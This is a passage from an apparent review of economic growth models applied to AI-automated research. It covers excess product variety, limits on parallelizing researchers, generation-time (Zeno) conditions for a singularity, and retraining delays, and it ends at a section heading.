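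### The problem of excess variety

Most second-wave models do not have diminishing returns as severe as Young's. In them, adding researchers to a product speeds up its improvement considerably, and growth hasn't accelerated only because researchers keep spreading out across more products. Trammell noticed that these models make the actual economy look extraordinarily wasteful.

Suppose the research workforce is fixed and each product improves at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. If the economy stops making half of its products and moves their researchers to the other half, the remaining products improve twice as fast from then on, while consumers lose variety only once. The models assume that people can make up for missing products by having enough of the others, which also keeps a fixed population from suffering badly when its range of products stops growing.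 The faster growth therefore eventually outweighs the lost variety, and consumers are better off after that.

The table shows how long this takes in an economy where quality doubles every ten years and σ is 4. Recovery is the time until output overtakes what it would have been without the cut. The last column uses Young's cost function with the same numbers as before and assumes smooth improvement within a generation.

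| Share of products kept | Immediate fall in output | Recovery if progress is proportional to researchers | Recovery with Young's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 21% | 3.3 years | 11 years |
| One tenth | 54% | 15 months | 13 years |
| One hundredth | 78% | 12 weeks | 17 years |
| One millionth | 99% | 35 minutes | 27 years |

With proportional returns, the more drastically the number of products is cut, the sooner the gains outweigh the losses. If the range of products could shrink smoothly towards zero and researchers could move instantly between products, output could become infinite in an arbitrarily short time. This can't happen in real economies, because they have a finite number of products and specialists need time to switch between them, but the recommendation to make far fewer products and subsidise research on the rest still holds.

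Trammell finds this implausible, because any country, large firm or philanthropic organisation could have adopted the policy at any time. Davidson's 2021 report had pointed out a similar problem with one model in the family, in which growth becomes hyperbolic if the range of products is merely held fixed. Trammell found the problem in almost all of the models. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, nobody in Stanford's growth group, including Jones, had noticed it, and as far as Trammell could tell, neither had the models' creators.

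Somebody could accept the conclusion that economic growth really has been this inefficient. Each entrepreneur needs a patent or a trade secret to make money, so the economy spends immense resources on developing new versions of products that already exist, and consumers get only a slightly wider choice. An explosion would then be easier, because automated researchers could produce extremely fast growth just by coordinating on a narrow range of products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago. Trammell considers this explanation much less plausible than diminishing returns.

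Young's cost function avoids the extreme result because concentrating researchers achieves so little. In the last column, a deeper cut takes longer to yield a net gain. The model still has some excess variety. Young notes that firms aim for too little improvement because they cannot charge later firms for the knowledge they pass on, and that a planner would choose faster improvement and fewer products. But the best policy is to cut variety by a definite amount, and this cannot produce infinite output. A growth ceiling limits the gains even more directly. In the example with a 6% ceiling, no reduction in variety could add more than 4.5 percentage points to growth.

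This defense gives anyone who believes the product-variety explanation a reason to favor severe diminishing returns, and a growth ceiling is their extreme form. Trammell has since become more doubtful. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that under standard assumptions, permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as making the economy about 100 times richer. Severely diminishing returns would avoid that conclusion, but the working paper calls them empirically questionable and says they almost rule out any effect of population on growth by assumption.

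The second complaint is more damaging to the models, which use product variety to explain why more researchers have not meant faster growth. If extra researchers on a product achieve almost nothing anyway, there is very little left for variety to explain. Trammell concludes that spreading research across products is probably not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate.

The chip industry also gives some grounds for the empirical doubt. Companies raised their research effort 18-fold to keep progress steady, and it would be strange to pay for so much research if it barely affected the speed of progress. Competition could explain part of this, since a firm may spend heavily to keep up with its rivals even when the industry as a whole gains little. But competition seems unlikely to explain all of it, and the simpler reading is that chips became harder to improve and more researchers helped.

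### Replacing products that have run out of improvements

Bloom and colleagues find that individual products take more and more research to improve. Aghion and colleagues accept this but argue that growth can stay constant because the economy keeps replacing its products, which they call "resetting the innovation clock". Film cameras, for example, developed from simple boxes into sophisticated single-lens reflex models, and then there was little left to improve. The digital camera started a new series of improvements, in sensors, image processing and software.

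Their model separates research, in which new firms invent new products, from development, in which existing firms improve the products they have. A product runs out of possible improvements at a random time. Its quality then stops rising while the average continues to rise, and the firm closes once its product has fallen far enough behind. New firms, whose products can still be improved, replace the old ones. In the model, research productivity collapses for any one product, but the economy as a whole grows steadily.

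To get rough estimates, Aghion and colleagues fitted the model to the size and closure rate of American business establishments, with population growth of 1% a year and growth in consumption per person of 2%. In the fitted model, a product can be improved for a little over four years on average. Better quality accounts for 1.67 percentage points of growth and greater variety for 0.33. If population growth fell to zero, consumption per person would still grow at 1.78% a year, whereas in Jones's model its growth would eventually fall to zero.

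The result depends heavily on the assumption that a new product starts at a fixed fraction of the current average quality, 87% in the fitted version. The first digital camera, for example, benefits from everything learned across the economy so far, however advanced the economy already is. Without this assumption, each new product would start from the same low level, the gains would vanish whenever an old product disappeared, and long-run growth in the model would again require a growing population. Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that more recent groups of new American factories are more productive than earlier ones. This supports the idea that newcomers benefit from knowledge in the economy around them, but it does not show that the fraction will stay constant as technology advances, which is roughly the point in dispute with Jones.

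Trammell thinks this possibility keeps the debate open because measurements on individual products cannot rule it out. Trammell's best guess is that rising difficulty explains most but not all of the fall in research productivity.

The model also puts a finite ceiling on how fast a product's quality can grow. Below the ceiling, doubling the development staff makes a product improve 41% faster, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5. With that λ, returns to extra staff diminish too slowly to prevent the problem of excess variety, so Aghion and colleagues added the ceiling after comments from Trammell and Jones. They chose it so that it has no effect on the market economy they describe. Their figures imply that products still under development improve by about 4.4% a year, so the ceiling must be higher than that, but the data can't distinguish a ceiling of 5% from one of 500%.

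So the historical record gives little support to a low ceiling, even if the product-variety explanation is correct. The robot factory is still a good reason to think some ceiling exists, at numbers of researchers no economy has yet tried. Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of using them in parallel, and that this could change once machines make researchers abundant. But the factory's limit comes from the tools its engineers have now, and the ceiling would stay fixed only if those tools never got better at letting people work in parallel.

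## The case that better tools raise the ceiling

Tools for dividing up work improve over time. In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), Trammell makes the number of researchers who can work usefully at once depend on technology, instead of fixing a maximum growth rate. AI companies can already split one research project among many AI agents working at once, and Trammell gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce explosive growth. But past growth rates can't establish this on their own, and they are an even worse guide to when it would happen.

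### Why a second research team adds less than a second factory

A second research team needs different work from the first, whereas a second factory is useful even if it makes the same robots. The project must therefore have separate useful tasks that the teams can do at the same time, and somebody must be able to combine the results. Suppose one team is looking for a better way to adjust a model's parameters during training and another is looking for a better mix of training data. They can work side by side if the two improvements are independent, but if the best data depends on the training method, the second team may have to wait for the first.

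Trammell points out that even with an enormous number of chips, a laboratory couldn't run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, because there are far too many possibilities. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. With today's technology, storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose their experiments, and good choices depend on earlier results. Each experiment also has serial depth, because some of its computations must wait for others.

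Researchers also have to keep up with one another. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models a community whose members act at random times. On each turn, one researcher acts, making an advance if they are at the frontier and catching up if they have fallen behind. Each advance leaves everybody else behind, so most turns go into catching up. With 100 researchers, the next advance takes about 12 turns on average, and with 10,000 it takes about 125. The larger community gets through turns a hundred times as fast but progresses only about ten times as fast, so λ is 0.5.

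That model has no ceiling, since a large enough community could progress at any speed. Trammell's argument depends on the further claim that, with any given set of tools, some steps can't be divided up at all.

### The scarcer of two inputs

Write P for the largest research input that today's tools can absorb. Trammell proposes that effective research, E, depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel:

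E = min(L, P)

The simplest way to use this rule is to put E in place of L in the standard equation:

g = δ E^λ A^(−β)

Suppose again that 20 engineers need a year to double the robot factory's productivity and that λ is 1, but that current tools let at most 50 engineers work usefully. Hiring 30 more engineers cuts the time to just under five months, but hiring another 50 million after that doesn't cut it any further. To finish in ten minutes, the factory would need about a million engineers and tools that let all of them work usefully.

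Returns would probably diminish gradually as the workforce approached P, but the sharp version shows why evidence about today's researchers may not apply to a much larger workforce. Chan and colleagues argue that a larger automated workforce could speed up AI progress substantially, because progress would probably slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer human researchers or if they worked ten times more slowly. That slowdown is plausible, but it doesn't show that adding researchers would help. If laboratories already employ about as many researchers as they can use, making the workforce ten times larger would achieve nothing, even though cutting it to a tenth would be disastrous. Making researchers faster is also different from adding more of them, because faster researchers can shorten steps that have to happen in sequence.

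Chan and colleagues recognise that research is hard to parallelize and treat this as one kind of diminishing return within their estimate of r. But a constant λ cannot represent a ceiling.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a similar ceiling from tasks that only humans can do. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, even unlimited computing power can raise research capacity only to

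L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the human workforce and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times the human workforce when AI does 90% of tasks, and 10,000 times when it does 99%. This ceiling disappears under full automation. Trammell's remains, because machines also have to divide up their work and wait for results.

### Three possible outcomes

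In a software intelligence explosion on fixed chips, research input grows as fast as AI software improves. What happens next depends on how fast the ceiling on useful researchers rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- *The usual explosion.* Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, so the conventional result survives.
- *A slower explosion.* Parallelization technology improves more slowly than research input grows, but faster than the technological frontier advances.
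- *Faster growth without lasting acceleration.* Parallelization technology improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

A single extra exponent, θ (theta), is enough to illustrate all three. Let P rise in proportion to A^θ, so that when software gets 1% better, the tools can absorb θ% more researchers. While P is the scarcer input, the growth rate is proportional to

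A^(θλ−β)

Growth therefore accelerates only if θλ is greater than β. The date of the singularity follows from the same algebra as before:

T = 1/((θλ−β)g₀)

The table uses λ = 1, β = 0.7 and a starting growth rate of 100% a year. L and P are equal at the start.

| θ | Growth rate after 3 years | Software relative to start after 3 years | What happens eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000% | 2,150-fold | Singularity after 3.3 years |
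| 0.85 | 182% | 54-fold | Singularity after 6.7 years |
| 0.7 | 100% | 20-fold | Growth stays at 100% a year |
| 0.5 | 63% | 10-fold | Growth falls towards zero |
| 0 | 32% | 5-fold | Growth falls towards zero more quickly |

Raising θ above 1 has no further effect, because researchers are then scarcer than the tools for using them. Reducing θ from 1 to 0.85 doubles the wait, since θλ−β falls from 0.3 to 0.15. So when λ is only a little larger than β, a small shortfall in parallelization technology can cause a long delay.

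The slower case makes sense if we measure the "technological frontier" by the research effort needed to keep growth steady. Measuring it by A wouldn't work, because research input on fixed chips grows at the same rate as A, so nothing could grow faster than A but more slowly than research input. The effort needed for steady growth rises as A^(β/λ), or A^0.7 in this example, so the slower explosion happens when θ is between 0.7 and 1.

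Dividing the condition θλ > β by β gives θr > 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the general condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is that the product of three factors must exceed 1. The factors are the returns to research effort, how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities, and how strongly capabilities respond to more efficient algorithms. Trammell's limit affects the second factor because, once the ceiling binds, adding AI researchers increases effective research only if better AI also raises the ceiling.

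So we can adjust a historical estimate of r by multiplying it by θ or 1, whichever is smaller. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Progress accelerates only if θ is above 0.83 at the low end of that range, or above 0.53 at the high end. If r is below 1, no value of θ can produce an explosion on fixed hardware. The historical estimates can therefore count against an explosion, but they can't establish on their own that one would happen.

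If r is 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, θ must be above 0.72. AI software has recently become about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, the number of researchers who can usefully work together must grow by a factor of more than 2.2 each year, and faster once progress accelerates.

OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, but the company may have been far below its ceiling the whole time. If so, we can't infer much from its hiring about how fast the ceiling was rising. Most historical data has the same problem if, as Trammell believes, a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit.

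### When the number of useful researchers never rises

The last row of the table describes an economy whose tools never get better at letting researchers work in parallel. Growth falls from 100% a year to 12.5% after ten years and 2.8% after fifty, because the same number of useful researchers are working on ever harder problems.

With a growth ceiling of 100% a year, growth could stay at 100% forever. After ten years, software would be about 22,000 times as good as it was at the start, compared with 20 times if the number of useful researchers never rose.

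In this model, the growth ceiling is constant only in two special cases. Either the tools improve at exactly the rate needed to offset the rising difficulty of ideas, as in the row where θ is 0.7, or ideas don't get harder to find and the tools never improve. Economists who favour the product-variety models of the previous section have reasons to think ideas about a given product might not get harder to find. But the robot factory gives no reason to expect either case.

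In their review, Trammell and Korinek discuss the more general possibility that the maximum growth rate equals a constant times some function h(A) of technology. If h is flat, growth has a ceiling, but if h rises fast enough, automated research can still produce explosive growth. They add that we can only speculate about the shape of h today. In the example above, h(A) is A^(θλ−β), so researchers could try to estimate a number, θ, instead of an unknown function.

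### Research on parallelization itself

Treating θ as a constant hides an important part of the problem. Trammell notes that raising the ceiling is itself a research problem, subject to the same constraints as any other. We can extend the example by giving parallelization technology its own research equation. Suppose a fixed share of researchers works on it, with the same λ as in software research but a different rate of rising difficulty, β_P. Its growth rate is then

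g_P = δ_P E^λ P^(−β_P)

While the ceiling binds, E equals P, so g_P is proportional to P^(λ−β_P). This is a second feedback loop, in which better coordination tools let more researchers work on coordination tools. The loop accelerates if λ is larger than β_P.

Software then follows, and θ settles at β/β_P as long as P remains the scarcer input. With β at 0.7, a β_P of 0.82 gives the slower explosion in the table, and a β_P of 1 gives steady growth at θ = 0.7. If coordination tools are no harder to keep improving than software, θ is at least 1 and the usual explosion still occurs.

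So a lasting explosion needs λ to be larger than both β and β_P. Most of the debate about a software intelligence explosion has been about λ/β in AI software. If the ceiling binds and β_P is larger than β, the ratio that matters is λ/β_P, and there are no good measurements of it. Trammell says the value of parallelization technology has barely been studied and suggests testing it with growing groups of AI agents.

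Some parallelization technology is hardware. Faster chips, for example, shorten computations that have to happen in sequence. A software intelligence explosion would run on roughly fixed chips, so it couldn't rely much on this kind of improvement. θ might therefore be lower for AI software alone than for an economy that is also making better chips.

### The jump when machines replace human teams

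A new human researcher needs years of education and then has to learn how a particular laboratory works, while a new copy of an AI model can start with the same knowledge and context as existing copies. Copies can also share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell therefore expects a sharp but one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together when machines replace human teams.

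In the model of researchers catching up with one another, if 10,000 researchers always stayed at the frontier, every turn would produce an advance, instead of one turn in 125. The real gain would probably be smaller, because identical researchers working at the same time would often make the same advance. The gain is also limited, because once everyone is up to date, there is no catching up left to eliminate.

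But even a one-time jump could have enormous effects. If the tools in the table's example could initially absorb ten times as many researchers as there are, progress would accelerate as in the standard model until research input caught up with the ceiling.

| θ | Ceiling starts to bind after | Speed of progress by then | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.0 years | 10 times the starting pace | Stays at that pace |
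| 0.5 | 2.5 years | 4 times | Slows down |
| 0 | 1.7 years | 2 times | Slows down more sharply |

In the middle row, progress falls back to its starting pace after a little over six years, but by then software is 100,000 times as good as at the start. If progress had stayed at its starting pace, software would be only about 500 times as good. So even if parallelization technology improves too slowly to sustain an explosion, it can still allow a very large burst of progress.

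These calculations leave out the jump in research input. If research input rises a thousandfold but the tools can support only ten times the human workforce, research hits the ceiling immediately and progress speeds up by a factor of at most 10^λ.

This affects the timing even in Trammell's first case. With λ at 1 and β at 0.72, a thousandfold jump in research input cut the time to the standard model's singularity from 26 months to 19 hours. If the tools can absorb only ten times the human workforce at first, and θ is 1, the singularity still arrives, but after about 2.6 months, which is about a hundred times as long.

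Forethought estimates that fully automating AI research would initially make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. The estimate draws on surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific ways automation could help and a simple model of software progress. It also accounts for shortages of computing power, so it doesn't directly measure how well researchers can work in parallel.

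Still, the two kinds of model would be hard to tell apart at the moment of automation. Suppose research input rises a thousandfold and progress becomes eight times as fast. That could mean either that λ is 0.3 and there is no ceiling, or that λ is 1 and the tools can absorb only eight times as much research as before. If research input then rises another thousandfold, progress becomes eight times as fast again in the first case, but doesn't speed up in the second unless the tools have improved.

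### Faster progress without more researchers

AI could also speed up research by making each researcher better. Trammell expects AI systems to improve their research taste, meaning their judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, much more quickly than humans can. The standard model describes a "labour explosion" in which AI gets cheaper to run but no smarter. Ord treats that model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on increasing its own intelligence. But the model may overstate progress if tools can't absorb the extra labour, which would make gains in ability more important.

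To include ability in the example, suppose that each 1% improvement in software also makes research φ% more productive, without adding any researchers. The condition for acceleration becomes

θλ + φ > β

If β is 0.7, λ is 1 and θ is 0.5, growth accelerates when φ is above 0.2. If φ were 0.3, the singularity would arrive after ten years, but without the gain in ability, growth would dwindle.

It is less clear that φ could stay constant. An engineer with excellent judgement might improve the robot factory in two rounds of testing instead of ten, but couldn't do it in less than one. Once one round is enough, better judgement helps only if it shortens each round or increases the improvement each round produces.

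Trammell and Korinek suggest that machines could also avoid some of the limits of human brains. People exchange information slowly, so a larger human research effort has to rely on many separate minds. A laboratory could instead use its computing power to run larger, well-integrated systems, so the returns to extra resources might diminish more slowly. The difficulty of finding new ideas might also grow more slowly if part of it comes from the brain's inability to consider large combinations of ideas at once.

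Copying the best AI researchers would help for a different reason. Ekerdt and Wu, cited by Trammell and Korinek, find that average ability among researchers has fallen as a larger share of the population has gone into research. Without that decline, the estimate of λ/β for the American economy would be about three fifths instead of one third, which is still below 1.

Automated research might also benefit from less rivalry. Human researchers sometimes leave a leading laboratory to start a competitor, and in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell presumes that AI models won't. In some growth models this would speed up progress tremendously, because researchers would no longer spread out across competing products. But those are the growth models that imply excess product variety, which Trammell finds implausible.

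Rivalry between companies would also remain, and automation could make it worse. Trammell and Korinek describe a 2019 model by Aghion and colleagues in which innovation has two stages and AI speeds up only one of them. Firms that invest in the other stage keep their monopolies for less time, so they invest less, and overall growth falls.

AI researchers could eventually think in more varied ways than humans do, though today's models are much less varied. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Neural networks are easier to change than brains, so training copies differently should eventually produce more diverse teams. But identical copies are easy to coordinate partly because they already know the same things, so training them differently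 could sacrifice some of the one-time gain in coordination.

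## The case that the length of each research cycle sets the limit

Even AI researchers that coordinate perfectly can't benefit from a better model until someone has designed, trained and deployed it. The standard equation leaves out the months this takes.

Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the *generation time*, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. A continuous equation describes the growth well enough when the generation time is short, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away and the sound takes about a tenth of a second to go round. Such an equation is much less accurate for a loop that takes months. Ord's main result is that a singularity requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero.

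### Why a fixed delay rules out a singularity

Suppose each model builds the next, and the improvement depends on how good the current model is:

A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)

A starts at a finite level and each round adds a finite amount, so A is finite after any number of rounds. If every round takes three months, only 40 rounds fit into a decade. So A can't be infinite at any date, however steeply f rises.

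For example, if f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the continuous version of this equation reaches infinity exactly one round after the start. In the version with separate rounds, A grows doubly exponentially, rising to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after the sixth round, about 10 trillion. With three-month rounds, the first 10-trillion-fold improvement would take 18 months.

Laboratories keep finding improvements while a model is training, so they don't really work in separate rounds. Ord shows that the argument still holds if progress is continuous but depends on how good AI was a fixed time earlier. If that delay is three months, progress over the next three months depends only on models that already exist. Their capabilities are all finite, so A will still be finite three months from now, and the same reasoning applies to every later period.

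The length of each research cycle affects the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, in which software quality doubles faster and faster. Doubling times can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays fixed, as long as each generation brings more doublings than the last. But the third doubling takes 2.6 months, which is already shorter than a three-month training run, so the calculation holds only if runs become much shorter or improvements can be used without a new run.

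We can estimate the effect of the delay by letting better software reach the AI researchers only every three months. Research input then stays constant within each round, while ideas keep getting harder to find. Solving the standard equation over a round of length T gives

A_{n+1} = A_n (1 + βg_nT)^(1/β)

where g_n is the growth rate at the start of the round. The table uses Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β and an initial pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. It shows how many times better software is than at the start.

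| Months | No delay | Three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 26 | 6.5 |
| 15 | 375 | 13 |
| 18 | no value: infinite in month 16.65 | 28 |
| 24 | no value | 264 |
| 36 | no value | 11 million |

Growth still accelerates whenever r is above 1. Once A is large, A_{n+1} is roughly proportional to A_n^r, so with an r of 1.39 the number of digits in A rises by about 39% each round. But the acceleration takes longer with the delay. Progress averages ten times the starting pace only in the thirteenth round, after three years, whereas without the delay it reaches that pace after 15 months. By the thirteenth round, software has improved 11-million-fold, which is more than the low end of Forethought's range for how much improvement is possible.

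### Rounds that shrink towards zero

A singularity becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter. Let T_n be the length of the nth round and ΔA_n the gain it produces. Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if

Σ T_n is finite and Σ ΔA_n is infinite

So all the rounds together must take a finite time, and their gains must add up to infinity. Ord calls the requirement on time the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

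If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, and their combined gain is finite. If the total gain is finite, A never rises above that total. If the total time is finite and the total gain is infinite, every round is over by the date Σ T_n, and A passes every finite level before then.

Far exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. In Ord's example, the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. These lengths add up to infinity, though very slowly (more than 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years), so there is no singularity. Yet if A starts at 1, it grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a 620-digit number in 25 months.

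In an example Ord mentions in passing, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. The rounds take about 100.6 years in total, and A becomes infinite at the end of that time. But one day earlier, A has risen by only about 1,050. Anyone living through the two processes would find the one without a singularity far more explosive.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Ord also gives a simple version of an idea from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does all the work needed to keep doubling the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

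2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The total time is finite and each round doubles computing speed, so both conditions hold and the singularity arrives after four years.

The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was continuous and also included spending. In it, computing power per dollar doubled every four years with human researchers alone, and every two years once an equally large AI workforce joined them. At the spending Solomonoff used for a forecast, the equations reached infinity after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much cut this to under five years, while spending a tenth as much raised it to a little over 21.

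A singularity doesn't require each round to take half as long as the last. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that one occurs if computing speed grows with the square of knowledge, but not if it grows only in proportion. Suppose the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first. If the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total is infinite. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, located the boundary more precisely. If a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to x(1 + log x), its growth is doubly exponential, but squaring the factor in parentheses produces a singularity.

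If no doubling can take less than three months, the doublings in Ord's version take 24 months, 12, 6, 3, and then 3 each time after that. After four years, when the version without this minimum reaches its singularity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. Speed then doubles four times a year, which is sixteenfold annual growth. Computers are 512 times as fast as at the start after five years and 8,192 times as fast after six.

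Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If that is right, growth could stay super-exponential while AI shortens generation times, but it could not end in a true singularity.

### When a minimum length also caps the growth rate

Growth in this example settles at sixteenfold a year because each round only doubles computing speed. A minimum round length doesn't guarantee that growth will settle. In the earlier example with f(A) = A², every round took three months, but successive rounds multiplied A by 2, 3, 7, 43 and 1,807, so the growth rate kept rising, even though A never became infinite.

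To cap the growth rate, we also need a limit on the gain per round. If no round can take less than time T or multiply A by more than a factor m, the long-run growth rate can't exceed

ḡ = ln(m)/T

This growth ceiling resembles the one in the product-variety models, but it comes from the length of the loop rather than the difficulty of using many researchers at once. With m = 2 and T at a quarter of a year, the ceiling is 277% a year, compounded continuously, or sixteenfold growth each year. The table shows the largest possible improvement in a year for other values of m and T.

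| Largest gain per round | One-year rounds | Three-month rounds | One-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 5-fold | 130-fold |
| 2-fold | 2-fold | 16-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 10,000-fold | a trillion-fold |

A ceiling of fivefold a year would allow little acceleration from today's threefold, but most combinations in the table would allow a great deal.

Ord finds it plausible that A grows by a constant proportion each round, and describes what an explosion would then look like. At first, AI improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, AI approaches a ceiling on its level and progress flattens out.

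The assumption that each round brings the same proportional gain contradicts the standard equation when r is above 1. In the calculation with three-month rounds, each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last. If no round could more than triple the quality of software, the software would be about 18,000 times as good after three years, instead of 11 million times, and growth would settle at 81-fold a year. Such a limit might exist if a model can only design a successor somewhat better than itself, but nobody has measured one.

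### Shorter training runs and ways to avoid them

Different parts of AI research have very different generation times. According to Ord, designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, takes months. An AI agent can redesign its scaffolding, the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Ord doubts that the fastest loops could sustain an explosion by themselves, because an agent that keeps rewriting its scaffolding without changing the model would probably soon run out of useful changes. In that case, the length of training runs would still matter.

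Eth and Davidson describe other ways to reduce the time spent on retraining. Companies could improve an existing model through short bursts of further training or by modifying parts of it, or they could move to a kind of AI that needs less training. They could also shorten the training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

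Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining delays the acceleration. In its median case, software efficiency has to double five times before software research goes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long, and a company can achieve that by using one more doubling of efficiency to shorten training runs. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and the acceleration takes only about 20% longer. In a very aggressive case, where one doubling is enough to double the speed of research, retraining raises the number of doublings needed to two. Chan and colleagues' values fall in between, with retraining raising the number from about 2.6 to 3.6.

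This reasoning assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training a model still takes 100 or 30 days. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinitely good in the simulation.

| Doublings of software needed to double the speed of research | No retraining | 30-day run at the start | 100-day run at the start |
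|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

A sudden start delays progress much more than a gradual one, because the company has had no time to shorten its training runs. Even these simulations probably understate the problem, because they let a company train a single model continuously, so that it becomes a better researcher day by day. If there were a minimum wait between generations, software couldn't become infinitely good. The gradual case also assumes that companies can split up the work of training enough to finish it faster, and Forethought warns that the delay could be much longer if they can't.

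So far, training runs have been getting longer. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected runs to reach around nine months by about 2027 and then stop growing, because longer runs would not make economic sense. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) had put the limit at 14 to 15 months in *The longest training run*. They argued that a run started later, with better chips and algorithms, would outperform a longer one.

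The same argument favours much shorter runs when progress is fast. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date, its stock of chips is fixed, and a run can only use the software available when it starts. A run of length T gets more computing time if T is larger, but it has to start earlier, with worse software. If software improves at rate g, the result is proportional to

T e^(−gT)

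which is greatest when T = 1/g. With software becoming three times as efficient each year, the best length is about 11 months. If progress were ten times as fast, it would be about 33 days.

Today's months-long training runs are weak evidence of how short a run could be. The minimum depends on steps that have to happen in sequence, including successive updates to a model's parameters and any experiments that must come first. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such steps would hold back progress, and that it is unclear how much the workarounds can help.

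### What it would mean for a measure to reach infinity

So far A has stood for the quality of software, without an agreed way to measure it. The choice of measure can change the apparent shape of growth. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating for chess players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of those odds. Ord points out that choosing between a quantity and its logarithm doesn't affect whether there is a singularity, because if the quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm.

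Other choices do matter. If a system gets one task in 100 wrong, then one in 1,000, then none, its average number of tasks between failures goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while its success rate goes from 99% to 99.9% to 100%. The first measure has a singularity only because the system has stopped making mistakes.

Ord thinks a popular measure of AI progress has a similar weakness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes *time horizons*, which measure the length of task a model can complete by how long the task takes people. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Even unlimited computing efficiency might not make AI better than people at everything, because today's training methods work best where a computer can check the answers.

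### Fast progress without a singularity

A proof that AI progress can't become infinite is little practical reassurance. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) compares growth models to theories of gravity, which are useful even though they contain singularities. Solomonoff argued in 1985 that even if the equations broke down near infinity, the effective research community could still grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years. He compared the effect to a single year in which the world received relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers.

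Growth doesn't have to accelerate to be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI research became ten times as fast and stayed there, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace. Growth can also accelerate enormously without a singularity. If the growth rate starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points every month, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never becomes infinite. It is about 1,300 times its starting level after one year and 3 trillion times after two.

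It would also be hard to tell in advance which path AI was on. Whether there is a singularity depends on the lengths of all future rounds, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds were getting shorter, and how quickly.

The delay matters more than the absence of a singularity. In the calculation with three-month rounds, it gives society about three years before progress is ten times as fast, instead of 15 months. But it also makes successive models increasingly different. The first round improves software about 1.5-fold, and the twelfth improves it 54-fold. Ord worries that such large jumps would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Testers could run many tests on each new model in three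 months, but they would have no experience with anything close to it.

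## Do waiting time and computing power for experiments cap the gains from automation?

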